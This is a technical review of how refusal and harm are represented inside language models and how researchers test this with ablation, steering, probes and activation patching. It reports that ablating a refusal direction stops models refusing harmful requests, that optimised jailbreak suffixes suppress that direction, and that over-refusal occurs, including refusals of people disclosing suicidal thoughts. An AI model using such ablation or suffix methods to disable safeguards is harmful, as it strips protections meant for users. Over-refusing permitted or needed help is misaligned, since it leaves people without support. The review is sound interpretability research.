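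Ablation did little damage to the models' general abilities, so such damage does not explain why they stopped refusing. In the largest model of each family, scores on three tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics changed by between −1.4 and +1.5 points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. That test includes questions about conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to topics that models refuse to discuss.

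Arditi and colleagues also found evidence without editing activations directly. They took 128 harmful instructions that Qwen 1.8B refused and appended a string of characters that an algorithm had optimised to prevent refusal. The activations' similarity to the refusal direction fell to about the level seen with harmless instructions, but stayed high with a random string of the same length. This result cannot be an artefact of pushing activations to unnatural values, but it is a correlation, observed with one string on one small model.

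These results don't establish what the direction represents. The researchers say it might represent harm or danger, or have no simple interpretation, and they describe the study as an existence proof. Zhao and colleagues tried to separate some of these meanings with their reply-inversion test.

### One refusal direction or several

Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) challenged the idea that refusal has a single direction. According to *Minionese* (2026), a study of multilingual safety, they found that refusal is governed by "concept cones", infinite families of directions that can all mediate it. Such a cone contains every weighted sum of a few basic directions in which the weights are zero or more. If the basic directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the cone includes (1, 1) and (3, 1) but not (1, −1).

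Two directions in a cone don't necessarily correspond to two mechanisms, even if they are at right angles. Later layers compute non-linear functions of the residual stream, so ablating one direction at an early layer can change the component along the other in later layers. *Minionese* reports that Wollschläger and colleagues had to account for both linear and non-linear effects to identify distinct mechanisms.

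Joad and colleagues tested whether different reasons for refusing correspond to different directions. They computed 11 difference-in-means directions in each of three chat models. Some came from harmful requests, and others from requests that the model couldn't fulfil, that lacked necessary information or that treated the model as a person. One came from XSTest and targeted over-refusal. On Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were almost at right angles. Directions recomputed from new samples of the same category had an average similarity of 0.96 to 0.99, so sampling noise cannot explain the differences between categories.

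They then steered along each direction on 200 test prompts, 100 that the model should refuse and 100 that it should answer. They chose the prompts so that each unmodified model refused half of each group. Ten of the 11 directions raised the refusal rate to at least 85% for both groups in all three models. The exception was the direction for incomplete requests, which worked on Gemma but had almost no effect on Qwen.

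Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions act as a single control knob for refusal. The figures from strong steering are weak evidence for this, because any directions that make a model refuse almost everything will produce similar figures. They also tried weaker steering and report a similar trade-off between the two groups. But the calculation with u and v shows that directions with cosines of around 0.5 to a common direction would all trigger refusal if the steering were strong enough.

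Ablation gave a very different result. The table shows the share of previously refused harmful prompts that each model stopped refusing, for five of the 12 directions tested.

| Source of the ablated direction | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| Hate speech | 6.5% | 19.1% | 0.4% |
| Requests that treat the model as a person | 1.3% | 19.5% | 0.4% |
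| Over-refusal (XSTest) | 73.5% | 32.9% | 4.0% |
| Prompts from all 11 categories | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

Adding nearly any of the directions can trigger refusal, but ablating one from a single category usually removes little of it. Ablating a direction computed from all the categories together removes most of it. A cone would explain this. Suppose a model refuses when its activation has a component of at least 2 along either (1, 0) or (0, 1), and a prompt's activation is (3, 3). Ablating (1, 0) leaves (0, 3), so the model still refuses, but ablating the direction midway between the two leaves (0, 0), so the model no longer refuses.

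However, the paper's text is hard to reconcile with its table. According to the text, ablating the safety direction caused refusals to collapse on the harm-related categories but left refusal rates of roughly 30% to 50% on four others, whereas the table's figure for Gemma is 1.8%. The text and table both indicate that the combined direction has a broad effect.

Whether refusal appears to involve one direction or several thus depends on the test. Adding any of many different directions can cause refusal, yet removing one well-chosen direction can prevent most of it. The 13% to 30% of refusals that remained after the combined ablation could depend on other directions, or on part of the same component that an imperfect estimate failed to capture.

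The directions differ in the kind of refusal they produce. When asked how to steal from an old lady, a model steered along the direction for unsupported requests explained that it had no body. An automated judge classified 25 replies for each direction. On Gemma, every reply cited the model's limitations when steered along either the direction for unsupported requests or the one for requests that treat the model as a person. The pattern was weaker in other models. Steering Llama and Qwen along the direction for requests that treat the model as a person most often produced refusals on safety grounds.

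Joad and colleagues looked for what the directions have in common using a sparse autoencoder, a second neural network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a dictionary of thousands, each with its own direction. For each category, they selected ten features that were active more often on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones. Steering along the average of these ten directions also raised refusals, while random sets of features had much weaker and less regular effects. A small set of features recurred across the categories, and others were specific to one or a few.

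### Fifty-five kinds of harm

In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) looked for the same kind of structure in how a model represents harm. They trained a separate probe on Llama 3.1 8B for each of 55 categories of harm, such as employment scams and weapons, and compared the probes' weight vectors. In all but one layer, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the vectors' total squared length.

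The training data could have produced this apparently strong evidence for one harmfulness direction. Each probe compared ten harmful prompts with ten Alpaca prompts as the safe baseline. Any difference between Alpaca and the harmful dataset, including style, would therefore appear in all 55 probes. A better test would use different harmless prompts for each category, matched to it in topic.

The researchers then ablated either all 55 directions or only the dominant one, and ran the model on 100 harmful requests. They also tested the model's general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

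| Ablation | Safe replies to harmful requests | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 55% |
| All 55 directions | 91% | 51% |
| Dominant direction | 91% | 60% |

Ablation changed the share of safe replies by only two percentage points. Treating the two sets of replies as independent gives a 95% interval of about −6 to +10 points, so the test could have missed a modest increase or decrease.

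Steering along the dominant direction had a much larger effect. At the strongest settings, every reply was safe, and MMLU accuracy fell slightly. Steering also reduced the success rate of AutoDAN, an automatic method for writing jailbreaks, from 94% to 50%.

Shah and colleagues suggest that ablation may have had a weak effect because information about harm remained in the activations. After removing each probe's direction, they trained new probes on what was left, and these could still detect harm accurately. The interventions also covered only five layers, so the other layers could still have supplied the information. The model may therefore use the harm direction, and not just be controllable through it, even though ablation had a weak effect.

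The steering result is ambiguous for a different reason. The researchers found the dominant direction using singular value decomposition, which identifies an axis but leaves its sign arbitrary. Subtracting a multiple of the direction could therefore move activations away from harm or towards it. Moving them towards harm might make replies safer by causing refusals, as adding a harmfulness direction did in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. Reporting the effects of both adding and subtracting the direction, and how many harmless requests the steered model refused, would help to determine which way the activations moved.

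### Features that a truth probe reads and features that affect answers

A direction can influence behaviour even if much of what a probe detects along it has little effect. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, took a truth probe whose direction was already known to affect behaviour and broke it down into sparse autoencoder features to find out which ones contributed to that effect.

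They gave Gemma 2 9B 1,600 factual statements, told it to answer deceptively, and recorded whether it replied "True" or "False". They then ranked the autoencoder's 16,384 features in two ways. The first used |w·d|, where w is the probe's weight vector and d is a feature's direction, which put the features closest to the probe first. The second used the gradient, which measures how much a small change in a feature shifts the model's preference for "True" over "False".

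The two rankings shared two of their top 16 features and 22 of their top 200, far more than the roughly 0.02 and 2.4 expected by chance. Still, most of the features closest to the probe were not the ones the answer was most sensitive to. The researchers then ablated groups of features of equal size and counted how many answers changed.

| Ablated features | All statements, 16 features | Average of five resamples, 23 features | Held-out statements, 28 features |
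|---|---|---|---|
| High in both rankings | 13.0% | 10.5% | 12.2% |
| High in the probe ranking only | 6.1% | 5.9% | 8.5% |
| Random | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

With 54 features from the first group, the share of changed answers rose to 27%. The probe's output showed the opposite pattern. Ablating the second group shifted it by 24%, compared with 5% for the first group.

Part of this result follows from how the groups were chosen. Features were chosen for the first group partly because small changes in them affect the answer, so ablating them should change more answers. The gap was also smaller on held-out statements (12.2% against 8.5%).

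The probe ranking also ignores how active each feature is. A feature that is never active on these statements adds nothing to the activations, so ablating it has no effect, however closely it matches the probe. When Tiwari and colleagues selected 16 features by their actual contribution to the probe's output, ablation changed 17.6% of answers, compared with 6.1% for the 16 features closest to the probe. The probe was a reasonable guide to the features that matter once activity was included. The result is evidence against inferring causes from a probe's weights, but much weaker evidence against using probes to find them.

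Ablating the features didn't make the model honest, either. In a test on 800 statements, it changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only four the other way, whether or not the new answer was correct. This shows that the features influenced which word the model chose, but not that they represent truth.

### Why ablation can have no effect

If ablating a direction changes nothing, the model may not use that direction, or it may have a backup. Suppose a model refuses whenever its component along either of two directions is above 10, and both components are 20 on harmful prompts. Ablating one direction leaves the other component at 20, so the model still refuses. Each direction looks unnecessary when tested alone, although removing both would stop the refusals.

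*Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (Prakash, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) found this kind of redundancy in two chat models, where some features related to refusal became active only after earlier ones were suppressed. Ablating a direction at every layer prevents later layers from rebuilding it but doesn't stop them from carrying the same information along another direction.

Researchers can look for backups by fitting a new probe after ablation, as Shah and colleagues did, or by measuring which other features become more active. They can also remove several directions together, but they must then compare the result with removing the same number of random directions, as in amnesic probing.

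A null result could also come from a poor estimate of the direction or from too few prompts. A confidence interval makes it easy to check whether there were too few prompts. A study that reports "no effect" with an interval from −30 to +5 percentage points has not ruled out a large fall in refusals.

### Why steering can have too large an effect

Steering can move activations to values that no prompt would produce. If the added vector is as long as the activation and at right angles to it, the result points 45 degrees away from the original and is 41% longer. Later layers did not learn to handle such inputs, so their response may reveal little about how the model works normally. Shah and colleagues rescaled each steered activation to its original length, which prevents the increase in length but not the change in direction.

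Steering with the difference between the two class means is more moderate, because it moves the average harmless activation to the average harmful one. Arditi and colleagues used this difference, but they computed it at one token position and added it at every position. A shift that is normal at the last template token could be extreme elsewhere.

Steering can also work just by changing the first words of the reply. A language model generates each token from the text so far, so once it has written "I'm sorry, but", a refusal is the most natural continuation. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) directly tested this explanation for a different kind of refusal, in which a model admits that it doesn't know the answer instead of inventing one.

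Kazei tested Qwen3 1.7B on 784 factual questions. The model answered 235 correctly, declined 147 and answered 402 incorrectly. A probe on the activations before the reply distinguished refusals from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.944. It was 7.4 percentage points more accurate than the best classifier that used only features of the question.

Kazei then looked for a refusal direction with the probe, with a sparse autoencoder and by optimising a direction for its effect. The three directions were 50 to 81 degrees apart. Steering along any of them, with a vector no longer than the activation, made most wrong answers open like refusals, usually with "As". The strongest intervention did this every time.

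Only about a third of these openings led to refusals. In the rest, the model went on to answer the question. Judging the replies by their first word would have made the success rate look about three times too high.

Kazei also forced Qwen to begin with the refusal opening, without changing its activations. The share of complete refusals was again about a third. Steering Qwen therefore had no more effect than supplying the opening words. On Gemma 2 2B, 30% to 40% of replies became complete refusals when the added vector was shorter than the activation, and 87% when it was longer. The longer vector may have had a deeper effect on the decision to refuse, or it may have pushed the activations so far that the model could produce little else.

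Steering in the opposite direction turned most refusals into wrong answers but left correct answers intact. Kazei concludes that the direction controls whether the reply opens as a refusal, without affecting what the model knows. The models are very small, and Qwen judged the replies itself, although its labels for the original answers agreed well with those of a stronger model with web search. The result may not hold for refusals of harmful requests, but experiments on those could easily include the same forced-opening test.

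### Controls and what they rule out

Each control compares the intended explanation with a particular alternative.

| Control | Alternative explanation that it tests |
|---|---|
| Random directions of equal size | Any disturbance this large would have the same effect. |
| Several doses | The effect appears only when activations are far outside their normal range. |
| Both signs | The intervention damages the model, so adding and subtracting have similar effects. |
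| Coherence and general ability | Refusals fall because the model writes nonsense, or rise because it can no longer answer. |
| Harmless prompts | The direction changes the refusal rate regardless of what the user asks. |
| Forced opening words | The direction affects only the start of the reply. |

Random directions are a fairer comparison for steering than for ablation. A researcher can steer with a random vector of the same length as the original, but the size of the change from ablation depends on how much of the activation lies along the ablated direction. For an activation of length L in d dimensions, the component along a random direction is typically about L/√d, or about 1.6 for an activation of length 100 in 4,096 dimensions. If the component along the refusal direction is 20, ablating it changes the activation more than ten times as much as ablating the random direction, so a null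 result for the random direction is almost guaranteed. A better control is to ablate an unrelated direction along which the activations have a component of similar size.

In the truth-probe study, ablating random features left the model's next-token probabilities almost unchanged, so the result provides little evidence about the effect of a larger disturbance. The comparison with features that only the probe uses is more informative because ablating them did alter the activations.

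Coherence checks also vary in strictness. Tiwari and colleagues counted an output as coherent if it was "True" or "False", but a badly damaged model could still produce either word. Arditi and colleagues used more demanding benchmarks, though they consider each of their measures of coherence flawed.

In Joad and colleagues' results, steering made the model refuse more harmful prompts and more harmless ones, without making it better at telling the two apart. Overall accuracy, the share of harmful prompts refused and harmless ones answered, was 50% by construction before steering and stayed within about four points of that afterwards.

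Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026), in *Risk and Refusal*, combined several of these controls in a study of how models respond to people who disclose suicidal thoughts. Refusing to engage with such a person can itself be a safety failure. Depending on the dataset, Phi-4-mini refused or deflected 21% to 28% of the disclosures, and Llama 3.1 8B refused or deflected 10% to 19%.

The researchers tested whether these refusals depend on the same direction as refusals of harmful requests. They computed the direction from general harmful and harmless instructions, excluding anything about suicide or self-harm so that the direction couldn't simply encode that topic. They checked its effects on held-out instructions of both kinds before using it on the disclosures. In both models, they ran ablation and steering and compared each with the same intervention using random directions of matched size.

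To have enough refusals to study, the researchers selected every disclosure that a model had refused and, where available, an equal number that it had answered. For Phi-4-mini, this gave 646, 626 and 138 disclosures from the three datasets. If replies vary between runs, some of the selected refusals would disappear on a second attempt without any intervention. They therefore generated new replies from the unmodified models under the same settings and used those as the baseline.

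The researchers also based one dose on the model's own behaviour. A response protocol developed with clinicians lowered the activations' average component along the refusal direction. The researchers measured this drop, subtracted the same amount when the protocol was absent and added it back when the protocol was present. If the protocol lowered the component from 12 to 8, for example, the dose would be 4 in each case. This tests both subtraction and addition with a shift that the prompt itself can produce, so any effect is less likely to come from extreme activations.

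Ablation reduced refusals, which suggests that the general refusal direction contributes to them, but it did not reliably improve the quality of the replies. An automated judge checked the replies for 29 specific problems, such as ignoring distress or agreeing with harmful beliefs, and in several cases found more of them after ablation. The clinicians' protocol reduced both refusals and these problems. Counting only refusals would have missed this difference between the two approaches. The interventions covered only two models, and the researchers did not correct their statistical tests for the number of comparisons, so isolated small effects could be due to chance.

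### Requiring an ablation test

Most of Joad and colleagues' directions could control refusal through steering, but removing them had little effect. Researchers could therefore require a necessity check before claiming that a model uses a direction. They would ablate the direction on new prompts, calculate a confidence interval for the change in behaviour, and accept the claim only if the whole interval lies on the predicted side of zero.

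This would be stricter than relying on probe accuracy and steering, and it would prevent the error in the example with u and v. It would also encourage researchers to improve their estimates. Joad and colleagues' combined direction would pass in all three models, while several of the single-category directions might fail or have effects too small to matter.

The check has less support as a general rule for deciding what a model uses. It would wrongly reject a direction that has a backup, and the evidence of redundancy in refusal suggests that this is a realistic problem. A failed check means only that the behaviour doesn't depend on this direction alone, not that the model ignores harm.

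Passing the check does not prove that a direction is correctly named either. The mixed direction in the earlier two-coordinate example would pass on harmful, alarmingly worded prompts despite being misnamed, so the test set must also include prompts that are harmful but calmly worded, or harmless but alarmingly worded.

Whether a model appears to depend on a direction can also change with the prompt format. When Arditi and colleagues ablated their direction in Llama 2 70B, the model gave harmful answers to 62.9% of requests without a system prompt and to 4.4% of the same requests with the default system prompt. A claim that a model depends on a direction therefore needs to state the prompt format used in the test.

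## Swapping activations between prompts

Ablation and steering can give a model activations that no prompt would produce. Activation patching instead uses values the model computed on a second prompt. Suppose the two prompts are "How do I kill a person?" and "How do I kill a process?", and each word is one token, so that the positions line up.

1. Run the model on the harmful prompt, called the donor, and save its activations.
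2. Run it on the harmless prompt, called the recipient, and record the output.
3. Run it on the recipient again, but overwrite the residual-stream vector at one token and layer with the donor's vector from the same place. Later layers then compute as usual.
4. Measure how far the output has moved, and repeat for other tokens and layers.

The measurement requires a refusal score, such as the output layer's score, or logit, for "Sorry" minus its logit for "Sure". Then

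recovery = (patched − recipient) / (donor − recipient)

If the score is 4 for "person" and −2 for "process", and the patch raises the harmless prompt's score to 2.5, recovery is (2.5 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.75. A recovery of 0 means the patch left the score unchanged, and 1 means the score reached the donor's. Zhang and Nanda (2023) scale logit differences the same way in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*.

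Some patches have results that follow from the architecture alone, so only the others are informative. Patching a token before "person" does nothing, because the activations there are identical in both runs. Patching the last template token after the final layer always gives a recovery of 1, because the model computes its first word from that vector. Patching every token at once at any layer also gives a recovery of 1, because the later layers then receive the same activations as in the donor run.

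### Two directions, two questions

Copying activations from the harmful prompt into the harmless one tests whether they are enough to cause a refusal, while copying in the other direction tests whether the refusal depends on the activations being replaced. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the two results can differ. In the example, the reverse patch might lower the harmful prompt's score only from 4 to 2.5, a recovery of (2.5 − 4) / (−2 − 4) = 0.25.

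Such a gap can arise when two components, A and B, both respond to harm.

| How the model combines A and B | Copy A from harmful to harmless | Copy A from harmless to harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Either one triggers refusal | model now refuses | model still refuses |
| Refusal requires both | model still answers | model stops refusing |

A researcher who patches in only one direction will miss A in one of these rows. The kind of redundancy in the first row can also make an ablation fail. Redundancy often hides a component only partly. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backup components made up for about 70% of a lost contribution, leaving 30% visible.

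A patch that is enough to cause a refusal doesn't show where the model recognised the harm. A vector at layer 20 already contains the results of the first 20 layers, so copying it can cause a refusal even if the model recognised the harm at layer 5, at a different token.

### What patching adds

Patching between matched prompts controls for everything the prompts share. Both example prompts are questions and both contain "kill", so neither feature can explain the effect of a patch between them. Ablation lacks this control because it removes everything a component contributes. Researchers can also patch one place at a time to see at which tokens and layers the difference between the prompts affects the reply.

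Zhang and Nanda provide evidence that natural activation values matter. They studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". The model relies on particular attention heads, which are the parallel parts of a layer's attention update. On ordinary prompts, the heads that copy the answer put an average of 0.58 of their attention on it.

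To make a contrasting prompt, the researchers either replaced one name with the other or added random noise to that name's vector. With replacement, the heads worked as before but attended to the other name. With noise, they split their attention between the two names (0.26 and 0.21). Restoring an earlier group of heads raised recovery to 1.04 with replacement but only 0.49 with noise. The noise had disturbed the mechanism the researchers wanted to study, and Zhang and Nanda warn that ablation can do the same.

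Patching reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Each copied vector occurs naturally in the donor run, but placing a vector from "kill a person" among vectors from "kill a process" creates a combination that no prompt produces.

### Good pairs and a sound measure

A patch transfers every difference between the prompts, and harm may not be the only one. A person is alive and a process is not, so the example pair cannot separate harm from the killing of a living thing. Pairing "person" with "mosquito" would help, because both are alive. Researchers also need pairs in which other words make the request harmful, because a result from one pair may not hold for another.

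The model's scores on the two prompts must also differ clearly. If they differ by only 0.1, a trivial change of 0.05 counts as a recovery of 0.5. Researchers therefore tend to drop pairs that the model fails to distinguish, so their results provide little information about the model's mistakes.

Both methodological papers recommend logit differences over probabilities. The same contribution can look negligible or decisive when measured in probability, depending on the starting point. Raising the logit difference between two answers by 2 moves the probability of one of them from 0.2% to 1.8% if the difference starts at −6, but from 27% to 73% if it starts at −1. Probabilities can also hide components that work against an answer, because a probability already near zero can't fall much further.

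Logit differences can also mislead, because a patch that damages the model may push all its logits closer together. If the two prompts have scores of 4 and −2, a patch that brought the difference to 0 by breaking the model would still give a recovery of 2/6, or 0.33. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the logits of both answers separately. A score based on the first word may also overstate the effect on the whole reply, as Kazei's steering experiments showed.

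### Patching refusal in text models

Patching studies of refusal differ in what they copy and what they measure. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) paired harmful prompts with neutral ones, copied the output of harm-detecting heads from one prompt to the other, and measured how much a second group of heads then wrote along the refusal direction. In five of six models, copying one way accounted for 19.5% to 34.6% of the gap in this measure between the two prompts, and copying the other way accounted for 39.4% to 70.6%. In Llama 3, the figures were 0.7% and 18.2%.

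This is good evidence that detection contributes to refusal in the five models, though most of the gap in the weaker direction must have other causes. The measured outcome is a quantity inside the model, so the percentages are not the share of refusals that would change.

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) instead scores each patched layer by the logit difference between the most likely refusal and compliance tokens. For a model that reasons before answering, the study had to remove the reasoning block to find such tokens. The score therefore measures how the model would begin an answer without reasoning, which may not match whether it would refuse or comply after reasoning.

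*Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) counts refusals on 160 pairs of adversarial and benign prompts in two models with three billion parameters. It compares the final token with an earlier one where previous tracing had located the start of refusal. Some of its patches cover three layers and up to six tokens at once. Zhang and Nanda found that patching several layers together typically gave a peak at least 20% higher than the sum of the effects of patching each one alone, so a result from a three-layer patch doesn't establish that any one of those layers matters.

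### From the changed word to the final token

Dehghan Tarzjani, Wijewardena and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts*, used patching to follow a safety judgement through three vision-language models, which take images as well as text. They wrote 57 pairs of prompts that differ in one word or number and become unsafe only in combination with an image. For a picture of a railing at the edge of a drop, one prompt asks whether the user can stand "behind" the railing and the other asks about standing "beyond" it. The models had to answer "Yes" if the combination was safe and "No" if it was not.

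The researchers kept the pairs that differed in exactly one token and that the model classified correctly. They then copied one vector at a time between the safe and unsafe runs, in both directions, at every layer and at each token from the changed one onwards. In the early layers, recovery was close to 1 at the changed token and close to 0 at the final token. In later layers this pattern reversed. The table gives the layer (numbered from zero) at which average recovery at the final token first exceeded 0.5 when copying from the safe run into the unsafe one.

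| Model | Layers | Pairs | Crossing layer | Recovery one layer earlier | Recovery at that layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 64 | 36 | 45 | 0.426 | 0.694 |
| InternVL3 8B | 28 | 32 | 19 | 0.350 | 0.617 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 26 | 26 | 0.496 | 0.813 |

In the other direction, the crossings came at layers 45, 19 and 25. Gemma's crossing differs by one layer between the two directions, but this means little because its recovery at layer 25 was already 0.496 in the first direction.

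Any model of this type would show some such shift from the changed token to the final token on any question whose answer depends on one word, including a question about capital cities. At the input, the runs differ only in the changed token, and at the last layer, the answer depends only on the final token. The informative findings are how deep in the model the shift occurs, how abrupt it is, and how little effect the tokens in between have. Despite their small effects, several of those tokens may still carry the information jointly.

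The choice of measure probably makes the shift look more abrupt. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues computed recovery from the probability of "Yes" relative to "No", not from the logit difference that Zhang and Nanda recommend. If the logit difference is −4 in one run and 4 in the other, a patch that covers a quarter of that distance recovers only 0.10 of the difference in probability, and one that covers three quarters recovers 0.90. A steady change in the logit difference across layers would therefore look like a jump in probability.

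The study also compared patching with a probe at the final token, fitted to the other pairs. The probe's AUROC for the model's own verdict first exceeded 0.9 at layers 42, 18 and 21, one to five layers before patching crossed 0.5. One explanation is that a verdict can be readable while later layers are still collecting evidence from earlier tokens. If a safe verdict were copied into the unsafe run at that stage, the unsafe evidence still present in that run would partly overwrite it. But the exact gap isn't meaningful, because 0.9 and 0.5 are arbitrary thresholds on different scales and the probe was tested on all 57 pairs.

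At the crossing layers, the probe predicted the model's verdicts with an AUROC between 0.982 and 1.000. Its AUROC for the correct labels levelled off at 0.84 to 0.94, because the probe reproduced the model's mistakes. An operator who used this probe as a monitor would mostly learn the model's existing verdict.

Adding the average difference in activations between safe and unsafe runs, computed from the other pairs, changed verdicts in about the same layers as patching did. The activations at the final token therefore share a component across many pairs. This component could represent safety or only the word "Yes". Asking the models to answer "Yes" for unsafe combinations would distinguish these possibilities, much as the reply-inversion test distinguished harmfulness from refusal. The models also did not refuse anything here, because they were instructed to classify the prompt without answering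 it.

A second set of 60 pairs kept the prompt fixed and changed part of the image, such as a traffic light. Patching the image tokens in the edited region worked in early layers, and patching the final token became more effective at layers 44, 18 and 26, on 25, 15 and 25 pairs respectively. In 46 of the 60 pairs, the images also differed outside the intended region, which may partly explain why recovery in early layers was generally below 1. The similarity between the layers for text and image edits does not establish that text and images share a direction.

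### The subspace illusion

So far, each patch has replaced a whole vector or a component's whole output. Researchers who want to test a particular direction v, of length one, can copy only the part along it:

h′ = h(recipient) + ((h(donor) − h(recipient))·v) v

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can succeed along a direction that the model does not use. Suppose an activation has two coordinates. The first, a, tracks harm but does not affect later layers. The second, b, can affect later layers but is 0 on every prompt. The donor activation is (1, 0) and the recipient activation is (−1, 0).

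| Patch | Result | Value of b that later layers read |
|---|---|---|
| Along a | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Along b | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| Whole activation | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Along (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | 1 |

In the last row, the donor minus the recipient is (2, 0). Its dot product with v is √2, and √2 times v is (1, 1), which takes (−1, 0) to (0, 1). The donor and recipient differ only in a, but the patch also changes b, so the output changes even though the model never used a and never varied b. Checking the size of the patch would not expose the problem, because its length is 1.41, less than the distance of 2 between the two natural activations. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that a patch along one direction can never exceed that distance.

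Makelov and colleagues found a real case in GPT-2 small, using a task where the model must complete a sentence with the right one of two names. They searched for the direction whose patch most strongly changed the model's preference between the names, once in the residual stream and once in the 3,072 numbers inside an MLP. The MLP layer then compresses those numbers to 768, so at least 2,304 of their dimensions cannot affect anything later. The table shows how much each patch reduced the logit difference in favour of the right name. A 100% reduction removes the preference.

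| Location | Whole activation | Direction found | Direction without its unread part |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP in layer 8 | −8% | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 140.7% | 127.5% |

In the MLP, patching the direction had a large effect, but swapping the whole activation did not have the intended effect. Removing the part of the direction that no later layer reads eliminated most of the direction's effect. In the residual stream, all three patches worked. Every update at a token passes through the residual stream, so no earlier component can bypass a patch there. The third figure for the residual stream is approximate because Makelov and colleagues counted only the three heads most important to the task as readers.

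The danger is greatest when researchers optimise a direction for its effect, because the optimisation can select any mixture that produces that effect. A difference-in-means direction fitted to the same kinds of prompts is safer. In the example, b averages 0 in both classes, so that direction would be (1, 0), and patching along it would correctly have no effect.

### Whether it is an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, defend the search method, which some of them had developed. They accept that the effects occur but consider them discoveries about how networks represent information, not illusions. They also argue that the test of removing the unread part rejects directions that are clearly in use.

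Wu and colleagues use a small network from the original paper as their example. It copies its input x into the first and third of three hidden units, keeps the second at 0, and outputs twice the second plus the third. The output therefore depends on x only through the third unit. Patching that unit from an input of 5 into an input of 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. When Wu and colleagues remove the part of the unit's direction that cannot affect the output, the patch raises the output only to 1.8, which is 20% of the original increase.

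That figure depends on a scaling choice. Removing part of a direction leaves a vector with length less than one, but the patching formula requires length one. Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to make the direction look worse, but with the rescaled vector, (0, 2, 1)/√5, the patch gives an output of exactly 5, so the direction passes the test. The supposedly illusory direction, (1, 1, 0)/√2, leaves the same vector after rescaling, so it passes too. The test does not distinguish the two directions in this network, though not for the reason Wu and colleagues give. Makelov and colleagues note that the distinction is artificial here, because rotating the hidden coordinates exchanges the roles of the two directions.

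The dispute about GPT-2 matters more. Wu and colleagues object that patching the MLP direction changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. They add that a 50% reduction can be trivial, as when a probability moves from 0.505 to 0.5025. But GPT-2's average logit difference was about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1. A 46.7% reduction lowers those odds to about 6 to 1, a substantial change even though the predicted name stays the same.

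The critics have a stronger case about a second experiment, on factual recall, in which Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts. A direction fitted that way may only force one answer. The objection doesn't apply to the name task, where the researchers tested on new names and sentence templates.

Which side is right depends on the claim. A direction like the one in the MLP shows something the network can do when a researcher intervenes. But it is poor evidence about what the network does on ordinary prompts, because replacing the entire activation with a natural one had no such effect. The model could use two parts of the activation whose effects cancel out, but Makelov and colleagues think it implausible that this happens in MLP after MLP. Researchers who claim that a model uses a safety direction should therefore also report the effect of patching the whole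 activation at the same place. If patching the direction has a larger effect, they need to explain why. *Whose Effect Is It?* notes that this happened even with the residual-stream direction, at 140.7% versus 123.6% for the whole activation.

### Maps that can match anything

Patching along a direction amounts to rotating the coordinates, replacing one of them and rotating back. Some researchers suspect that models encode certain concepts non-linearly, which would require a more flexible map than a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm if there is no limit on the map.

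The reason is that the map itself can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones and determine the reply. Suppose it converts each activation into a label, "harmful" or "harmless", plus the rest of the information in the activation. Like a sufficiently expressive probe, a flexible enough map can label every activation correctly even if the network computes nothing about harm. After the researcher swaps the label, the map can convert the result back into whichever activation produces the predicted reply. The network only has to be able to produce both replies.

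Sutter and colleagues demonstrated this using language models with random weights. Their maps reached 100% accuracy on the same name task, meaning that after every swap the network gave the output the proposed algorithm predicted. They also matched the algorithm to small trained models that could not do the task.

The theorem doesn't apply if the map is restricted to linear functions, but that restriction assumes that the model encodes the concept linearly, and Makelov and colleagues' illusion arises even with linear patches. Sutter and colleagues found that simpler maps sufficed as training progressed, so the complexity of the map is informative, but they know of no principled way to trade it off against accuracy. A practical safeguard, similar to Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, is to fit the same kind of map to a copy of the model with random weights. If it matches a "harm" variable there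 just as well, its success on the trained model is no evidence that training produced such a variable.

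## Is the safety representation shared across languages?

Chat models often refuse a harmful request in English but answer it in a language with less training data, such as Amharic or Yoruba. A model may represent harm poorly in those languages, in which case it probably needs more training in them. Or it may represent harm well but fail to act on it, in which case a small adjustment to how it uses the representation might be enough. Researchers have tried to distinguish these cases by testing whether languages share a safety representation, but they mean different things by "share".

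### Four meanings of "shared"

A claim that English and Hindi share a safety representation can mean any of the following:

1. One probe works in both languages. A probe trained on English activations also separates harmful from harmless prompts in Hindi.
2. The directions are nearly parallel. A direction computed from English prompts and one computed from Hindi prompts have a cosine similarity close to 1.
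3. Each direction controls behaviour in the other language. Ablating the English direction stops refusals in Hindi, and ablating the Hindi direction stops them in English.
4. The same later components read the representation. Whatever turns recognised harm into a refusal in English does the same in Hindi.

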